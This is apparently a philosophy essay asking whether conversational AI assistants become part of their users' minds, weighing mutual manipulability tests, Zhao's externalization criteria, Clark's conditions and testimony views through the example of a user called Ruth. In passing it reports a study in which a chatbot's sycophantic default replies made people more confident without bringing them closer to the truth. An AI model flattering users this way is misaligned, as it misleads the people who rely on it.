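If Craver's test requires ideal interventions, nothing can pass it as part of a person's thinking, not even her neurons. Where an ideal intervention is possible, as it would be if Ruth and her assistant were separate things, it shows that one affects the other. Baumgartner and Wilutzky assume that a thought is not identical with the brain activity that realises it. Someone who rejects this assumption can escape their argument, but most people in this debate accept the assumption.

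The obvious repair is to allow fat-handed interventions when they affect only a whole and its parts. Baumgartner and Wilutzky raise two objections. First, to know whether an intervention on the eye movements in the copying task is allowed, we must already know whether the eye movements are part of the thinking. Second, the results would fit equally well with the intervention separately causing a change in the eye movements and a change in the thinking. They conclude that experiments can count against the claim that something is a part, but can never establish it.

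We would then have to choose between explanations on other grounds. If nobody ever manages to change one thing without directly changing the other, we could explain this by supposing that one is part of the other. It would be simpler to suppose that the two are only causally related. Baumgartner and Wilutzky expect each side to prefer whichever virtue, explanatory power or simplicity, favours its own view.

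Ruth's case shows how little an experiment could settle here. If the software update reverses her summary in May, the two sides disagree about whether her belief changes then or not until June, when she opens the app. An experimenter could find out what she believed in the weeks between only by asking her. She will look at the summary if she has her phone and rely on her memory if she doesn't, so either way the experimenter has to decide which side's account of belief to use.

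### What happens between the question and the answer

In *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* (2022), Gillett, Whyte, Kaplan and a fourth author answer the objection by redescribing the experiment. They say that researchers never really intervene on a whole, but start a task, watch what happens, and check that it finishes in the usual way. In the copying task, the input is the instructions and the arrangement of blocks, the output is the copied pattern, and the eye movements come in between. The experimenter intervenes only on the input or on the eye movements, so she can meet Woodward's requirement.

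Craver and his two co-authors had worked out this version with the example of a roundworm that backs away when someone taps its head. To find the parts of the mechanism, we ask what lies on the causal path from the tap to the retreat. They list the results that would be enough to show that a nerve cell's firing is on the path:

- When someone taps the worm but prevents the cell from firing, the worm retreats differently or not at all.
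- When someone makes the cell fire without a tap, the worm retreats.
- When the worm retreats normally after a tap, the cell fires.

The firing must also be of the same kind and roughly the same strength in all these experiments. Craver and colleagues present this as a way of gathering evidence. On their account, something is a part because it is causally between the input and the output, an idea they develop from Harinen's *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (2014).

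This version avoids the fat-hand problem, but Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that it turns finding the parts of a mechanism into finding the steps in a causal chain, so that constitution becomes a kind of causation. They add that it cannot be used to show that something is not a part. A person who loses one kidney can regulate her body's water as before because the other compensates, yet both kidneys were parts of the mechanism. Craver and colleagues give this example themselves to explain why passing the test is enough, but not necessary, for being a part.

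Whether constitution is a kind of causation may not matter much for a worm, but it matters a great deal for Ruth. In her case, the input is her colleague's question and the output is her stated opinion. Without the phone, she says only that she opposed the cap. When she is shown the summary, she gives the argument in it. Normally, the summary appears on her screen before she speaks. The assistant is plainly on the path from question to opinion, but Adams and Aizawa never doubted that. A printed newspaper that she keeps in a drawer and consults before answering is also on the path, although it failed the original test.

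In the copying task, people moved their arms to drag the blocks. These arm movements are also on the path, and they pass the test as well as the eye movements do. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, calls this the challenge of trivial extendedness and concludes that mutual manipulability alone can't settle whether minds extend. As Gillett and colleagues report her solution, we should count only what remains on the path however we measure the ability. People could have told the experimenter where each block goes without moving their arms, but they would still have had to look.

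This is an improvement, and it rules out the mouse and the screen. But to apply it to Ruth, we have to decide which ways of measuring her opinion are fair. If we may question her with her phone switched off, the assistant doesn't count as part of her mind. A defender of the extended mind will object that this is like questioning Inga after putting part of her brain to sleep. Whether that comparison holds depends on whether the assistant is part of what Ruth thinks with.

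### Degrees of integration

Whether an AI is part of a person's mind may be a matter of degree. *Operationalizing Extended Cognition* treats the two-way test as only one requirement, and adds that the person and the AI must be highly integrated on eight dimensions proposed by the philosopher Heersmink. One dimension is the direction of information flow. At one end, a thing influences a person who doesn't influence it, as a road sign does. Further along, influence runs both ways, as when someone writes a note and later reads it. At the far end, each continuously affects the other, as in a conversation.

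A scale like this describes Ruth's case better than a single dividing line would, because she can be closely integrated with her assistant in some respects and hardly at all in others. But it measures only how closely two things are connected, so someone who holds the embedded view can accept any score on it.

Zhao's preprint *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to say when an AI that models its user becomes part of the user's mind. Zhao argues that a large enough difference in degree becomes a difference in kind. The preprint starts from files that developers have begun to publish so that AI agents can imitate a colleague's style or a supervisor's way of giving advice. Most of these files are fixed descriptions of a person. Zhao thinks a system that keeps learning from someone while she adapts to it can change from a model of her into a component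 of her mind, if it meets three criteria together.

*Bidirectional adaptation* means that the AI has learned how this particular user decides, beyond what it knows about people in general, and that she has come to rely on this particular AI. She must do worse without it than if she had merely switched to an equivalent tool. The adaptations must also depend on each other and last for some time, and Zhao suggests at least six months. The formula is

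I(Hₜ; Aₜ) > τ

where H is the state of the human at time t, A is the state of the AI, and I is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one of them tells us about the other. The threshold τ comes from measuring people who work together on the same task.

*Functional equivalence* means that the AI can do what the user's own mind does. Its output must be indistinguishable from hers, it must cope with new cases about as consistently as she does, and its internal representations must be organised like the thing they represent. If she finds two films similar, for example, they should be close together in its record of her tastes. Zhao writes φ(c, S) for how well a system S performs a cognitive function c, on a scale from 0 to 1, and requires

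φ(c, Aₜ) ≥ (1 − δ) · φ(c, H₀)

where H₀ is the human before she had the AI and δ is a tolerance based on how much people differ. If people predict their own next-day scheduling decisions with 75% accuracy, and this varies by 8% of its value from person to person, the AI has to reach 0.92 × 75%, or 69%.

*Causal coupling* means that changing the AI's state changes what the user goes on to think, in a way particular to her. Experimenters could test this by altering the AI at random. Coupling requires that P(Hₜ₊₁ | do(Aₜ := a′)) differ from P(Hₜ₊₁), where Aₜ is the AI's state at time t and Hₜ₊₁ is the user's state at the next step.

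Zhao then combines the scores for different functions into a ratio, E. This is the AI's weighted total for how well it performs the functions, divided by the human's. Functions that matter more in the user's daily life get more weight. Zhao uses E to sort systems into five levels.

| Level | E | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Static | below 0.2 | Notebook, file system |
| 1: Reactive | below 0.2 | Autocomplete, spell-check |
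| 2: Coupled | 0.2 to 0.5 | Copilot, personal AI assistants |
| 3: Substitutive | 0.5 or more | Predictive scheduling, writing in the user's style |
| 4: Integrated | 0.5 or more | An AI that works across many areas of life (conjectural) |

Zhao counts systems at the two lowest levels as tools and systems from Level 2 upwards as parts of the user's mind. Otto's notebook is therefore a tool, so anyone who accepts Zhao's levels has to give up the example on which Clark and Chalmers built their case. The levels also fit badly with the three criteria, all of which were supposed to be necessary. Systems don't meet the criterion of functional equivalence until Level 3, but Zhao counts them as parts of the mind from Level 2.

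The boundary at 0.2 is easy to reach. Suppose scheduling has a quarter of the total weight in someone's life, and a program does it 80% as well as she does and does nothing else for her. Then E = 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The claim that the program becomes a candidate for being part of her mind at that point needs a strong argument, and Zhao doesn't give one.

### What 0.53 bits can tell us

The mutual information formula looks like the most exact part of the proposal, so it is worth working through a case. Suppose that on any evening Ruth is equally likely to prefer the candidate who promises to build and the one who promises a rent cap. Before we know anything else, our uncertainty about her preference is 1 bit, the same as for the toss of a fair coin. Her assistant stores a profile that matches her current preference 90% of the time, whichever it is. Once we have read the profile, the uncertainty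 that remains is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

so the profile carries about 0.53 bits about her preference. A pocket calculator carries 0, because nothing in it varies with whom she prefers.

Suppose an advertiser has bought Ruth's browsing history and built a profile that is also right 90% of the time. It too carries 0.53 bits, though Ruth doesn't know it exists. The figure would be the same whether the profile was based on her preference, her preference came from the profile, or the same news shaped both. Mutual information measures coupling only in the loosest sense, because it doesn't require one thing to affect the other.

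It can also be too low, especially for Ruth's firmest convictions. If she preferred the same candidate every evening, there would be no uncertainty to remove, so even a profile that was always right would carry 0 bits.

If the threshold τ is based on people who work together, some ordinary colleagues will exceed it. Either those colleagues are becoming parts of each other's minds, or exceeding the threshold doesn't show what Zhao needs it to show.

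### Do the other criteria exclude the advertiser?

Causal coupling excludes an advertiser who only watches. But advertisers use profiles to decide what people see. If someone altered Ruth's profile at random, she would see different advertisements, and if those advertisements worked on her, her preferences would change. Because the profile is about her, altering it would affect her differently from other people, so the profile would meet the criterion.

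Functional equivalence is more demanding, but it concerns the profile's quality, not its relation to Ruth. Zhao's own evidence about preferences comes partly from recommendation systems, which learn people's tastes from their choices and predict their next ones. A good enough commercial profile of Ruth could predict her choices in new cases and group things she finds similar.

A condition that Zhao states in words but leaves out of the formula does exclude the advertiser. Ruth has to do worse when she loses the system, and she does no worse when the advertisements stop. The condition is sensible, but if the company that runs her assistant also sells advertising and uses one profile for both, the profile could meet all the criteria. Her uncle could meet them too, if he has known her for thirty years, can tell what she would think of a new proposal, and could not be replaced by another planner.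 The criteria describe a close and lasting dependence, which defenders of the embedded view already accept.

Zhao relies on functionalism to argue that if a mind depends on a system, the system is part of that mind. Functionalists hold that something is a mental state because of what it does, whatever it is made of. But even if a system has a preference because it plays the same role as Ruth's, the preference might not be Ruth's. Her twin might have exactly the same preference, and it would belong to the twin. Zhao answers that a connected system is an extension of the user and becomes a separate replica only if someone cuts the connection. On this view, the connection alone is enough to make a copy part of the user, which is the inference that Adams and Aizawa called a fallacy.

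Zhao considers a similar objection, that an accurate model of the weather doesn't contain any weather, and replies that a weather model is outside the atmosphere, whereas the AI is in a continuous loop with its user. But a weather model could be in a loop too. If it directed aircraft that seeded clouds, it would affect the weather it predicted, and it still wouldn't contain any weather.

### The assumption that nothing is hidden

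This argument rests on what Zhao calls the hypothesis of no behaviourally invisible residual. The hypothesis covers mental functions whose effects on behaviour a system can learn, such as planning or expressing preferences. Zhao assumes that any inner feature that affects how these functions work will eventually show in behaviour, and that the AI can then learn it. Zhao allows that conscious experience and self-awareness may be different.

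Five predictions follow:

- An AI with enough data about a user will predict her decisions almost as well as she predicts them herself.
- Judges will be unable to tell its messages from human ones, or will do no better than they do in telling two people apart.
- People who use an AI for a long time will come to think in ways that reflect it, with more mutual information than there is between human collaborators.
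- Changes in the model and changes in the user will go together.
- The AI will recognise stress, tiredness and mood about as well as a human observer.

Researchers can test these, and Zhao says what would count against them, for example if predictions stopped improving for more than two years despite ten times as much data. Another test could distinguish externalisation from lost skill. If a person has only handed over some of her thinking, she and the AI together should do at least as well as she once did alone. If she has lost the skill, even the two of them together will do worse on unfamiliar problems. This test would work for scheduling, where we know what a good result is, but it is harder to say what counts as doing well when Ruth decides between candidates.

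But all five predictions could come true without refuting the embedded view, since they concern how well an AI can imitate, predict and influence people. Only the assumption about hidden features would count against that view, and Zhao's test of it doesn't detect such features. The test is to look for an AI that matches its user on the tasks it has learned but fails on related tasks that she finds easy. Such a failure would show that the AI had missed something, but it would also be a difference in behaviour, so what the AI had missed would not have been hidden.

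Zhao challenges critics to name an observable property that a system meeting all the criteria lacks, and says that otherwise the distinction is empty. This is a fair challenge to anyone who appeals to something undetectable, but Adams and Aizawa needn't do that. They care about what kind of process produces the behaviour, which researchers can study by looking inside a brain or a program. Two systems might give the same answers but differ internally in ways that researchers could detect with the right instruments. The argument about the mark of the cognitive was about whether those differences matter, and Zhao has assumed an answer to it.

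## Does a conversational AI qualify as part of its user's mind?

Zhao's criteria classify Otto's notebook as a tool and a good personal assistant as part of its user's mind. Clark's conditions, which he wrote with the notebook in mind, may give the opposite result. Whether they do depends on what Ruth gets from her assistant, which supplies different kinds of things.

Some of what the assistant supplies comes from Ruth, such as the notes on rents that she typed in March. Some is factual information that it looks up, such as the number of flats completed in her city last year. And some did not exist until she asked for it. Suppose that in June a colleague mentions a plan she has never considered, to cap rents only in older buildings. She asks the assistant what to make of it, and it writes three sentences on why someone with her views should oppose this cap too.

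### How a stored note reaches the screen

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, describe a program that answers questions using 58 of Clark's publications. They split the publications, nearly a million words, into 7,931 paragraphs. Software converted each paragraph into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that paragraphs with similar meanings got similar lists. When someone asks a question, the program converts it in the same way, finds the 20 closest paragraphs, and sends them with the question to a language model, which writes the reply. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. When asked who Otto was, the model identified him as the man with the notebook if it was given the paragraphs, but otherwise said that the name was Germanic.

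An assistant could search Ruth's earlier conversations in the same way. In June she might then read her own note, word for word, or a new text that the model has written from it. Otto's page, by contrast, doesn't change when he opens it. If the model rewrites Ruth's notes each time, it also selects afresh what matters in them, and she may not be able to tell her old opinion from a new one.

### Clark's conditions, one at a time

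| Condition | Notes Ruth wrote | Facts the assistant looks up | Judgments it generates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably available | Yes, while the service runs | Yes, while the service runs | Some answer is, but no particular one |
| Easy to get at | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| More or less automatically endorsed | Yes | Depends on the user | Depends on the user |
| Endorsed in the past | Yes | Only if she accepted them before | No |

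Clark is concerned, New Scientist reports, that a power cut or cyberattack would leave people who rely on online services vulnerable. That risk doesn't make Ruth's notes unavailable in his sense, since Otto could lose his notebook too. Generated judgments have a different problem, because the same question can get different answers on different evenings. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) explain in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* that a language model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. An algorithm picks one of the most likely, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. So no particular verdict on the older buildings was available to Ruth before she asked.

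A defender of the extended mind could reply that people believe many things they have never thought about. Inga, for example, presumably believes that the museum is not on the moon. But that belief follows directly from what she already believes about the museum, whereas the assistant's verdict on older buildings depends on its training as well as on Ruth's views. Another model with the same record might have advised her to support the plan.

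Access is less of a problem, though a search can fail. Smart and his co-authors asked their program about Clark's cat, Lolo. It found a passage that mentioned her when it searched by paragraph, but found nothing when it searched by whole sections. In the second case, the model's reply showed no sign that Clark owned a cat, even though the passage was in the store. Inga also sometimes fails to recall things she knows, so an occasional failure shouldn't disqualify Ruth's record.

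Automatic endorsement is harder to judge because it depends on the person. People seem to readily endorse what they take to be their own notes. In a 2019 University of Waterloo experiment described in New Scientist, volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it, and were highly confident that a word added later had been there all along. People may also endorse generated replies too easily. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to discover a rule while talking to a chatbot. The chatbot's default replies made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

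Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, imagines LLM-Otto, who has replaced his notebook with a chatbot that remembers their conversations. He has easy access to it, its answers are tailored to him, he uses it without thinking about it, and he trusts it. Osler counts this as highly integrated remembering. She treats integration as a matter of degree and stays neutral on whether the most integrated cases are what Clark and Chalmers meant by an extended mind. She then supposes that the chatbot includes a nonexistent museum among Otto's favourite places, and he goes looking for it. In her view, the error is in a process of remembering that spans Otto and the chatbot, not just in the information he received.

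If a belief requires past endorsement, Otto did not believe in the invented museum until he read about it, because he had never accepted that it existed. In that case, the chatbot misled him, as a careless friend might have. If past endorsement is unnecessary, he believed in the museum before he asked, provided the chatbot would have named it.

Rupert's objection about directory assistance is more serious for a language model, which can produce a verdict on any question, than for a telephone directory, which has a fixed number of entries. If Ruth would accept whatever the model produced, then without the requirement of past endorsement, she would already have an opinion on every housing law in the world. Chalmers's proposal that people must endorse information when they retrieve it would not help, because she would do so each time. Requiring past endorsement leaves only her notes and the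 summaries she has read and accepted. These have about as good a claim to be part of her mind as Otto's notebook has, but they are also the part of the assistant that most resembles a notebook.

### Hybrid systems and who does the retrieving

Clark is more welcoming to AI than this result suggests. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that people by nature build hybrid thinking systems, which combine brains with non-biological things. *Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on repetitive information-seeking with AI, reads him as saying that an AI system can in principle be part of a person's thinking. If he is right about human nature, we should not be surprised to find that AI systems are parts of people's minds. But a hybrid system can have parts that do no thinking, as Adams and Aizawa said of a person with her notebook.

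In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, Noller (2025) makes the broader claim that language models help constitute human agency and do not merely influence it from outside. He points out that they are built from human writing, reflect the purposes of the people who produced it, and change how people communicate and reason when the models enter conversations. Someone who holds the embedded view could accept these points, which describe close and mutual influence. Noller's further claim that the models help constitute agency is a proposal about how to describe that influence.

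Smart and colleagues are more cautious. They ask whether the store of Clark's writings in their program, Digital Andy, is part of the language model's extended system rather than the user's, as Otto's notebook is supposed to be part of his. Two of the difficulties they consider also arise for Ruth.

One is redundancy. The model had evidently been trained on Clark's work, because when they told it to impersonate him, it answered some questions well without the store. They compare this with an Inga who remembers the museum's address but looks it up in a notebook anyway. If the notebook guides her as Otto's guides him, they see no reason to treat it differently just because she could have done without it. If she reads the entry but relies on her memory instead, the notebook doesn't qualify for the same treatment. So half remembering her opinion doesn't disqualify Ruth's record, as long as she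 goes by the record.

The other difficulty is agency. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, but Digital Andy's model never starts a search itself. A separate app receives the question, searches the store, sends the results to the model and collects the reply. It is hard to see why the app should be part of the model's extended system when the model could equally be part of the app's. The paper therefore concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though this is the lead author's view and the three authors do not all agree on how much the problem matters. They think newer models may avoid it by starting their own searches when they are likely to answer badly without one.

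Ruth's role in retrieving her old views varies. When she asks the assistant what she concluded in March, she starts the retrieval, as Otto does. But OpenAI says of ChatGPT's memory, in a passage Osler quotes, that new conversations build on what it already knows about the user. If the assistant brings up Ruth's old views without her asking, she receives them as passively as Digital Andy receives Clark's paragraphs. The paper allows that a helper who anticipates what Otto needs might still be part of his extended system, so Ruth's passivity doesn't rule out the assistant being part of hers.

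A model that searches Ruth's record whenever it needs to know something about her uses it much as Otto uses his notebook. By that standard, the record could be the model's external memory as well as, or instead of, hers. Smart and his co-authors allow readers who dislike calling a model's processes cognitive to speak of extended computation instead. Nobody doubts that the server computes, so that term would not settle whether any of its computing is Ruth's thinking.

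### Should a careful user let the AI in?

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that a language model used well fails Clark's conditions, which require the user to endorse information automatically. Otto accepts the facts in his notebook without checking them. But language models tend to sound confident whether or not they are right, according to the 2024 and 2025 research that the paper relies on, so a careful user checks their answers before accepting them. Margondai and colleagues therefore describe a model used this way as "consulted, not extended".

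This is a good argument about careful users, but Clark's condition concerns what people do, not what they ought to do. If Ruth accepts everything she reads on her phone, she meets the condition. Oddly, the AI would then be part of a careless user's mind but not a careful user's. A defender might accept this result, because Inga's memories would be hers even if her memory were terrible and she trusted it far too much.

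The argument also treats everything the assistant supplies alike. A careful user could accept her own notes at once, check figures against another source, and think hard about new judgments. Most people are similarly selective with their own memories, trusting them for their address but going back to see whether they locked the door. Her notes could therefore still qualify as part of her mind, even though she does not accept everything else as readily.

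Margondai and colleagues prefer a different idea, the "AI extender", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed in 2019. As Osler summarises it, an AI extender is a system so tightly coupled with a person's thinking that she would lose the improved ability without it. Examples include a program that tags and sorts her experiences so that she can recall them, and one that alerts her to something she failed to hear. The definition does not require automatic endorsement, so a careful user can have an extender. Margondai and colleagues also like that it directs attention to things researchers can measure, such as whether the person's own skill declines.

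Hernández-Orallo and Vold appeal to the extended mind, but on the embedded view, too, someone can lose an ability along with a tool, as a short-sighted person does when she loses her glasses. The idea of an extender is useful for studying dependence, but we can't use it to decide whether the thing a person depends on is part of her.

### Finishing someone else's sentence

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think Clark's conditions fit AI badly because the conditions assume a static environment. Otto's notebook does nothing until he uses it, and any purpose in the process comes from him. It therefore makes sense to say that the less he notices the notebook, the more it has become part of his thinking. But suppose a tennis racket predicts its user's strokes and adjusts them without her knowledge. She may not notice the racket for that very reason, so her not noticing it is poor evidence that the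 strokes were entirely hers.

Midtended cognition is a proposed term for cases in between, where an AI takes part in forming an intention. In the example given for it, a speaker is telling colleagues that a philosopher's writing is too something, but can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker uses it to finish the sentence. The opinion is still the speaker's. In the AI version, a program offers the word. Midtention occurs when a program's output helps constitute a person's intentional making of something, and she keeps some sense of being its author.

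Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo classify exchanges of complete messages as conversation, so on their account Ruth's evening discussions don't make the assistant part of her mind. Software that completes her phrases as she writes to her councillor about rents could qualify. They distinguish the two cases by how finely the person's and the system's contributions are interwoven, from whole texts through sentences and words down to movements and, one day perhaps, nerve signals. How much information the system has about the person's history and situation is a separate scale. An assistant with years of Ruth's messages could score high on that scale while still only conversing with her.

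The distinction captures something that Clark's conditions miss. It is much easier to say which opinions in a long conversation came from whom than to divide up a sentence that two parties wrote word by word. But the definition requires the program's contributions to "become constitutive" without giving an independent test of when they do. A feeling of authorship can't be that test, since the paper itself notes that people may adopt a suggestion because it fits what they meant, out of laziness, or because they fear their own wording is worse. Adams and Aizawa could also treat the missing word as they treated the request for salt, and say that the colleague caused the speaker to think of "abstruse" but that her thought was wholly in her head.

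Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo conclude that this kind of AI use is closer to social cognition, the ways people think with and about each other, than to tool use. They don't regard it as fully social because they hold that language models are not agents. In a later paper, *Incorporating Machine-Others*, Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) try to describe what happens to the human side of the exchange. They write in the enactive tradition, which regards thinking as something that living agents do in dealing with their surroundings and one another. They say that users incorporate language models in two ways.

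In the instrumental way, a person comes to count on the tool as part of what she can do, as a blind man does with his cane. A researcher who can get a summary of 20 articles within ten minutes plans her week around that. In the linguistic way, a person picks up the model's manner of speaking until it becomes her own. Cuffari and colleagues cite a study of YouTube videos and talks that suggests words typical of ChatGPT have spread into people's speech.

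These two kinds of incorporation have different implications for where a mind ends. What Ruth has incorporated linguistically stays with her when the phone is off. The assistant caused her new way of putting things, but her brain now implements it. So the more completely she incorporates the AI in this way, the less reason there is to say that her mind extends into it. Instrumental incorporation is closer to what Clark has in mind, because the person still needs the tool. But we would also expect someone who merely depends on a tool to plan around it.

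### An adviser that is nobody

If Ruth's uncle tells her that the plan for older buildings is bad, she has his testimony. She can trust him, question him, and blame him if he was careless. Perhaps the assistant's answers are testimony too, and the assistant is a second party rather than a part of her.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) supports this view by observing that people treat chatbots as informants in ordinary conversation. Users argue with them, get annoyed at evasive answers, and cite what they say. Designers encourage this by making systems that speak in the first person, apologise and correct themselves. The paper allows that some users, such as researchers and developers, may consistently treat the output as data to check, but its claim about the role chatbots usually play seems right.

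But an AI that plays the role of a witness may not be one. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits what people have told each other, through the texts it learned from, but not a speaker's standing, and that nobody in the conversation takes responsibility for what the model asserts. Cuffari and colleagues reach a similar view from their account of agency. On their account, a conversation between people needs two parties with purposes of their own, and the model has none. They call it a "library-that-talks", a phrase they borrow. The user has to make sense of the exchange alone, which they call susceptive sense-making.

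A source, such as a barometer, can be worth trusting without being a speaker. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two standards for knowledge. Reliabilists ask whether a belief came from a process that usually gets things right, and the paper finds that chatbots increasingly meet this standard. Internalists require the believer to justify the belief by other beliefs or some basic ones. The paper argues that chatbots fail this standard, and that people need this kind of justification to pass knowledge on. On this view, Ruth could not defend the assistant's verdict to her colleague just by citing its good record, because she would need to grasp the reasons herself.

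Even if a chatbot can't testify, it isn't necessarily part of the user's mind. A fuel gauge can't testify, and it isn't part of the driver. Clark's conditions depend more on how Ruth receives the answer. If she weighs it as she would her uncle's opinion, she doesn't endorse it automatically, so it fails the conditions. If she takes it as a reminder of what she thinks, it may pass. She could do both in one evening. Osler says that a chatbot can serve as a thinking tool and at the same time seem like another person, whose agreement makes an idea feel shared and therefore real. This combination may make the third kind of output, the new judgment, especially easy to mistake for the first, because it appears in the same window as Ruth's own notes and seems to have the support of a second opinion.

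### One provider, millions of users

Robert Clowes imagines a Cloud-Otto who keeps his favourite places in New York in an app. As Osler retells the story, the company changes the free version, which now gives him the city's ten most popular places instead of his own list. He doesn't notice, and goes where everyone else goes. Osler adds a version in which the chatbot's memory of past conversations moves behind a paywall, so LLM-Otto gets generic recommendations.

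OpenAI retired its model GPT-4o in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users, many of whom protested, according to Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*. Bye and Kuhlmann object to commentators treating the protests as a symptom of confusion about what the model was, when users said that something in the interaction had mattered to them. The protests don't show whether those users lost part of their minds, since people also grieve for a friend who moves away, and a skilled worker may struggle without a familiar tool.

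Outside control does not by itself stop something from being part of a mind. If the manufacturer of the Tetris player's implant could alter it by radio, the implant would still do part of his thinking while it worked. The provider's own aims don't seem to matter either. Noller reports the philosopher Haraldsen's argument that older aids to thinking, such as the art of memory, served their users' goals, while many digital systems serve corporate interests that may conflict with them. That conflict gives Ruth a reason to be careful about what she relies on, but it doesn't settle whether the AI is part of her mind.

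Control affects whether the assistant meets the conditions over time. If an update replaces the summary that Ruth accepted in March, she may trust the assistant as much as before, but her past endorsement doesn't apply to the new text. A record that she can lock, or that shows her every change, would be a stronger candidate for part of her mind than one the provider can rewrite without telling her.

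Ruth's notes are hers alone, but the model that generates new judgments for her also does so for millions of others. Suppose the provider updates it one night so that its answers favor rent caps more. If its judgments already counted as its users' beliefs, many people would change their minds about rent caps overnight, before consulting it again. It is simpler to say that a source they all consult has changed, and that they may change their minds when they next consult it. This also explains why their opinions would shift in the same direction. The case isn't a refutation, because a shared object could in principle be part of two minds, as a couple might share one notebook. But it gives Rupert's conservatism more support than Otto's notebook did.

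### Does a language model have content of its own?

Adams and Aizawa can no longer cite language as something only brains handle, but they could argue that brains and devices learn it differently. Margondai and colleagues note that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, while developers train language models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. The difference is real, but it concerns how the two learn, not what happens when Ruth asks a question. Relying on it also invites Piredda's objection to treating typical human minds as the standard.

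That leaves nonderived content. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo hold that a language model has only derived intentionality ("intentionality" is the philosophical term for a thought or sentence being about something). An AI might work out a new arrangement of road signs for a city from a few instructions and a lot of traffic data. The signs would have a purpose that nobody had spelled out, but Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo would say that the system and its signs still get their purposes from the people who built the system and produced its data. They likewise regard a language model's text as new but its meaning as derived.

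This seems right about the words on Ruth's screen, as it was about Otto's notes. It is less clearly right about what goes on inside the model. No one agreed that a certain pattern of numbers in it would stand for rents. The pattern acquired its role in training, and researchers have to investigate to find out what that role is. Adams and Aizawa said that no community could give firing neurons a meaning by convention. The same seems true of these numbers, so if they have meaning, convention is a poor explanation of it.

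They might still lack nonderived content. A model that learned about rents from text is connected to rents only through what people wrote. Whether that connection is enough depends on which natural condition nonderived content requires, and that question is unsettled. So requiring nonderived content rules out the text that the assistant displays, considered by itself, but no longer clearly rules out the process that produced it.

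Having nonderived content might not help the model's case for being part of Ruth's mind. Her uncle's thoughts have nonderived content, and that is why we regard them as his. A model with such content starts to look like another thinker whom Ruth consults, and Adams and Aizawa can exclude a model without it just as they excluded the notebook. A defender of extension can reply that parts of Ruth's own brain have such content without being other thinkers, and that Diva's silicon circuit might too. But each of those parts serves one person and affects her other thoughts without her having to read a message and decide whether to believe it.

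## Can beliefs, preferences and values lie partly in an AI?

The summary Ruth read and accepted in March is the best candidate for a belief of hers among everything on her phone. According to the summary, a rent cap would mean fewer new flats. In April she hears a talk about a city where building carried on after a cap because the cap exempted new flats, and she becomes much less sure that caps stop construction. She doesn't mention the talk to her assistant, so the summary doesn't change.

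If the summary were a belief like Ruth's others, the talk should have affected it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses a psychological model called BENDING, in which a person's beliefs form a network with her evidence and what she thinks other people expect. When one belief changes, the beliefs tied to it change too, and those with stronger ties change more. Ruth's opinion about rent caps is closely tied to what she knows about other cities. The summary has no such ties, so nothing she learns can change it until she tells the assistant.

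### A record that stays the same and a record that updates

The philosopher S. Orestis Palermos defends the extended mind but takes this difficulty seriously. Capriati (2026) reports in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law* that Palermos accepts that the notes in Otto's notebook may not be standing beliefs, because standing beliefs are integrated with a person's other information and keep changing with it.

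One could reply that people often fail to connect things they know. Ruth might never have thought about rents again after the talk, and her old opinion would have stayed in her head unchanged. But her memory could at least have made the connection without her doing anything, which a page in a notebook can never do.

If Ruth had told an assistant about the talk, it could have rewritten the summary and then checked her other notes on housing for anything else the talk put in doubt. In *The Write Kind of Memory*, Popple (2026) argues that Otto's notebook does not match Inga's memory because biological memory reconstructs what it recalls and helps regulate what a person accepts as true. This objection is weaker against an assistant than against a notebook, because an assistant that composes a new answer from old notes is also reconstructing.

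A summary that the software revises in the background behaves more like a belief than the March version, but it no longer has Ruth's endorsement. If the assistant asked her to approve every revision, Ruth, rather than the software, would be bringing the summary into line with her other beliefs.

Perhaps there is no fact about what Ruth believes in April. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, point to a passage where Clark and Chalmers say that in intermediate cases it may be indeterminate whether a belief is present, or the answer may depend on the standards that apply when someone asks. This fits Ruth's case quite well. A friend who wants to know how she would argue in a debate tomorrow with her phone in hand should read the summary, while one who wants to know whether the talk changed her mind should ask her.

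### Extending the remembering but not the belief

Palermos also argues that even if the notes are not beliefs, Otto's mind extends because his whole process of storing and retrieving information extends. His test for whether an object is part of such a process is continuous two-way interaction with the person during the task. Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* uses the same test to exclude the desk and lamp of someone writing.

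An assistant does better than a notebook on this criterion, as it did on Craver's test. The criterion still describes coupling, so it has the same problem with thermostats and talkative uncles. But suppose the criterion is right, and the assistant is part of Ruth's remembering on the evenings when she uses it.

It would follow that part of a process was outside her head for an hour or so, but not that any of her opinion was on a server while she slept. Anyone who falls back on the claim that only the remembering extends concedes the critics' main point, that Otto has no belief about the street until he looks it up.

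In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler agrees with Clark and Chalmers that the notebook entry and an ordinary standing belief have the same status, but concludes that neither is strictly part of the mind, because only occurrent states are. On Gertler's view, standing beliefs count as mental in a derivative way, because they can become occurrent or shape occurrent thoughts.

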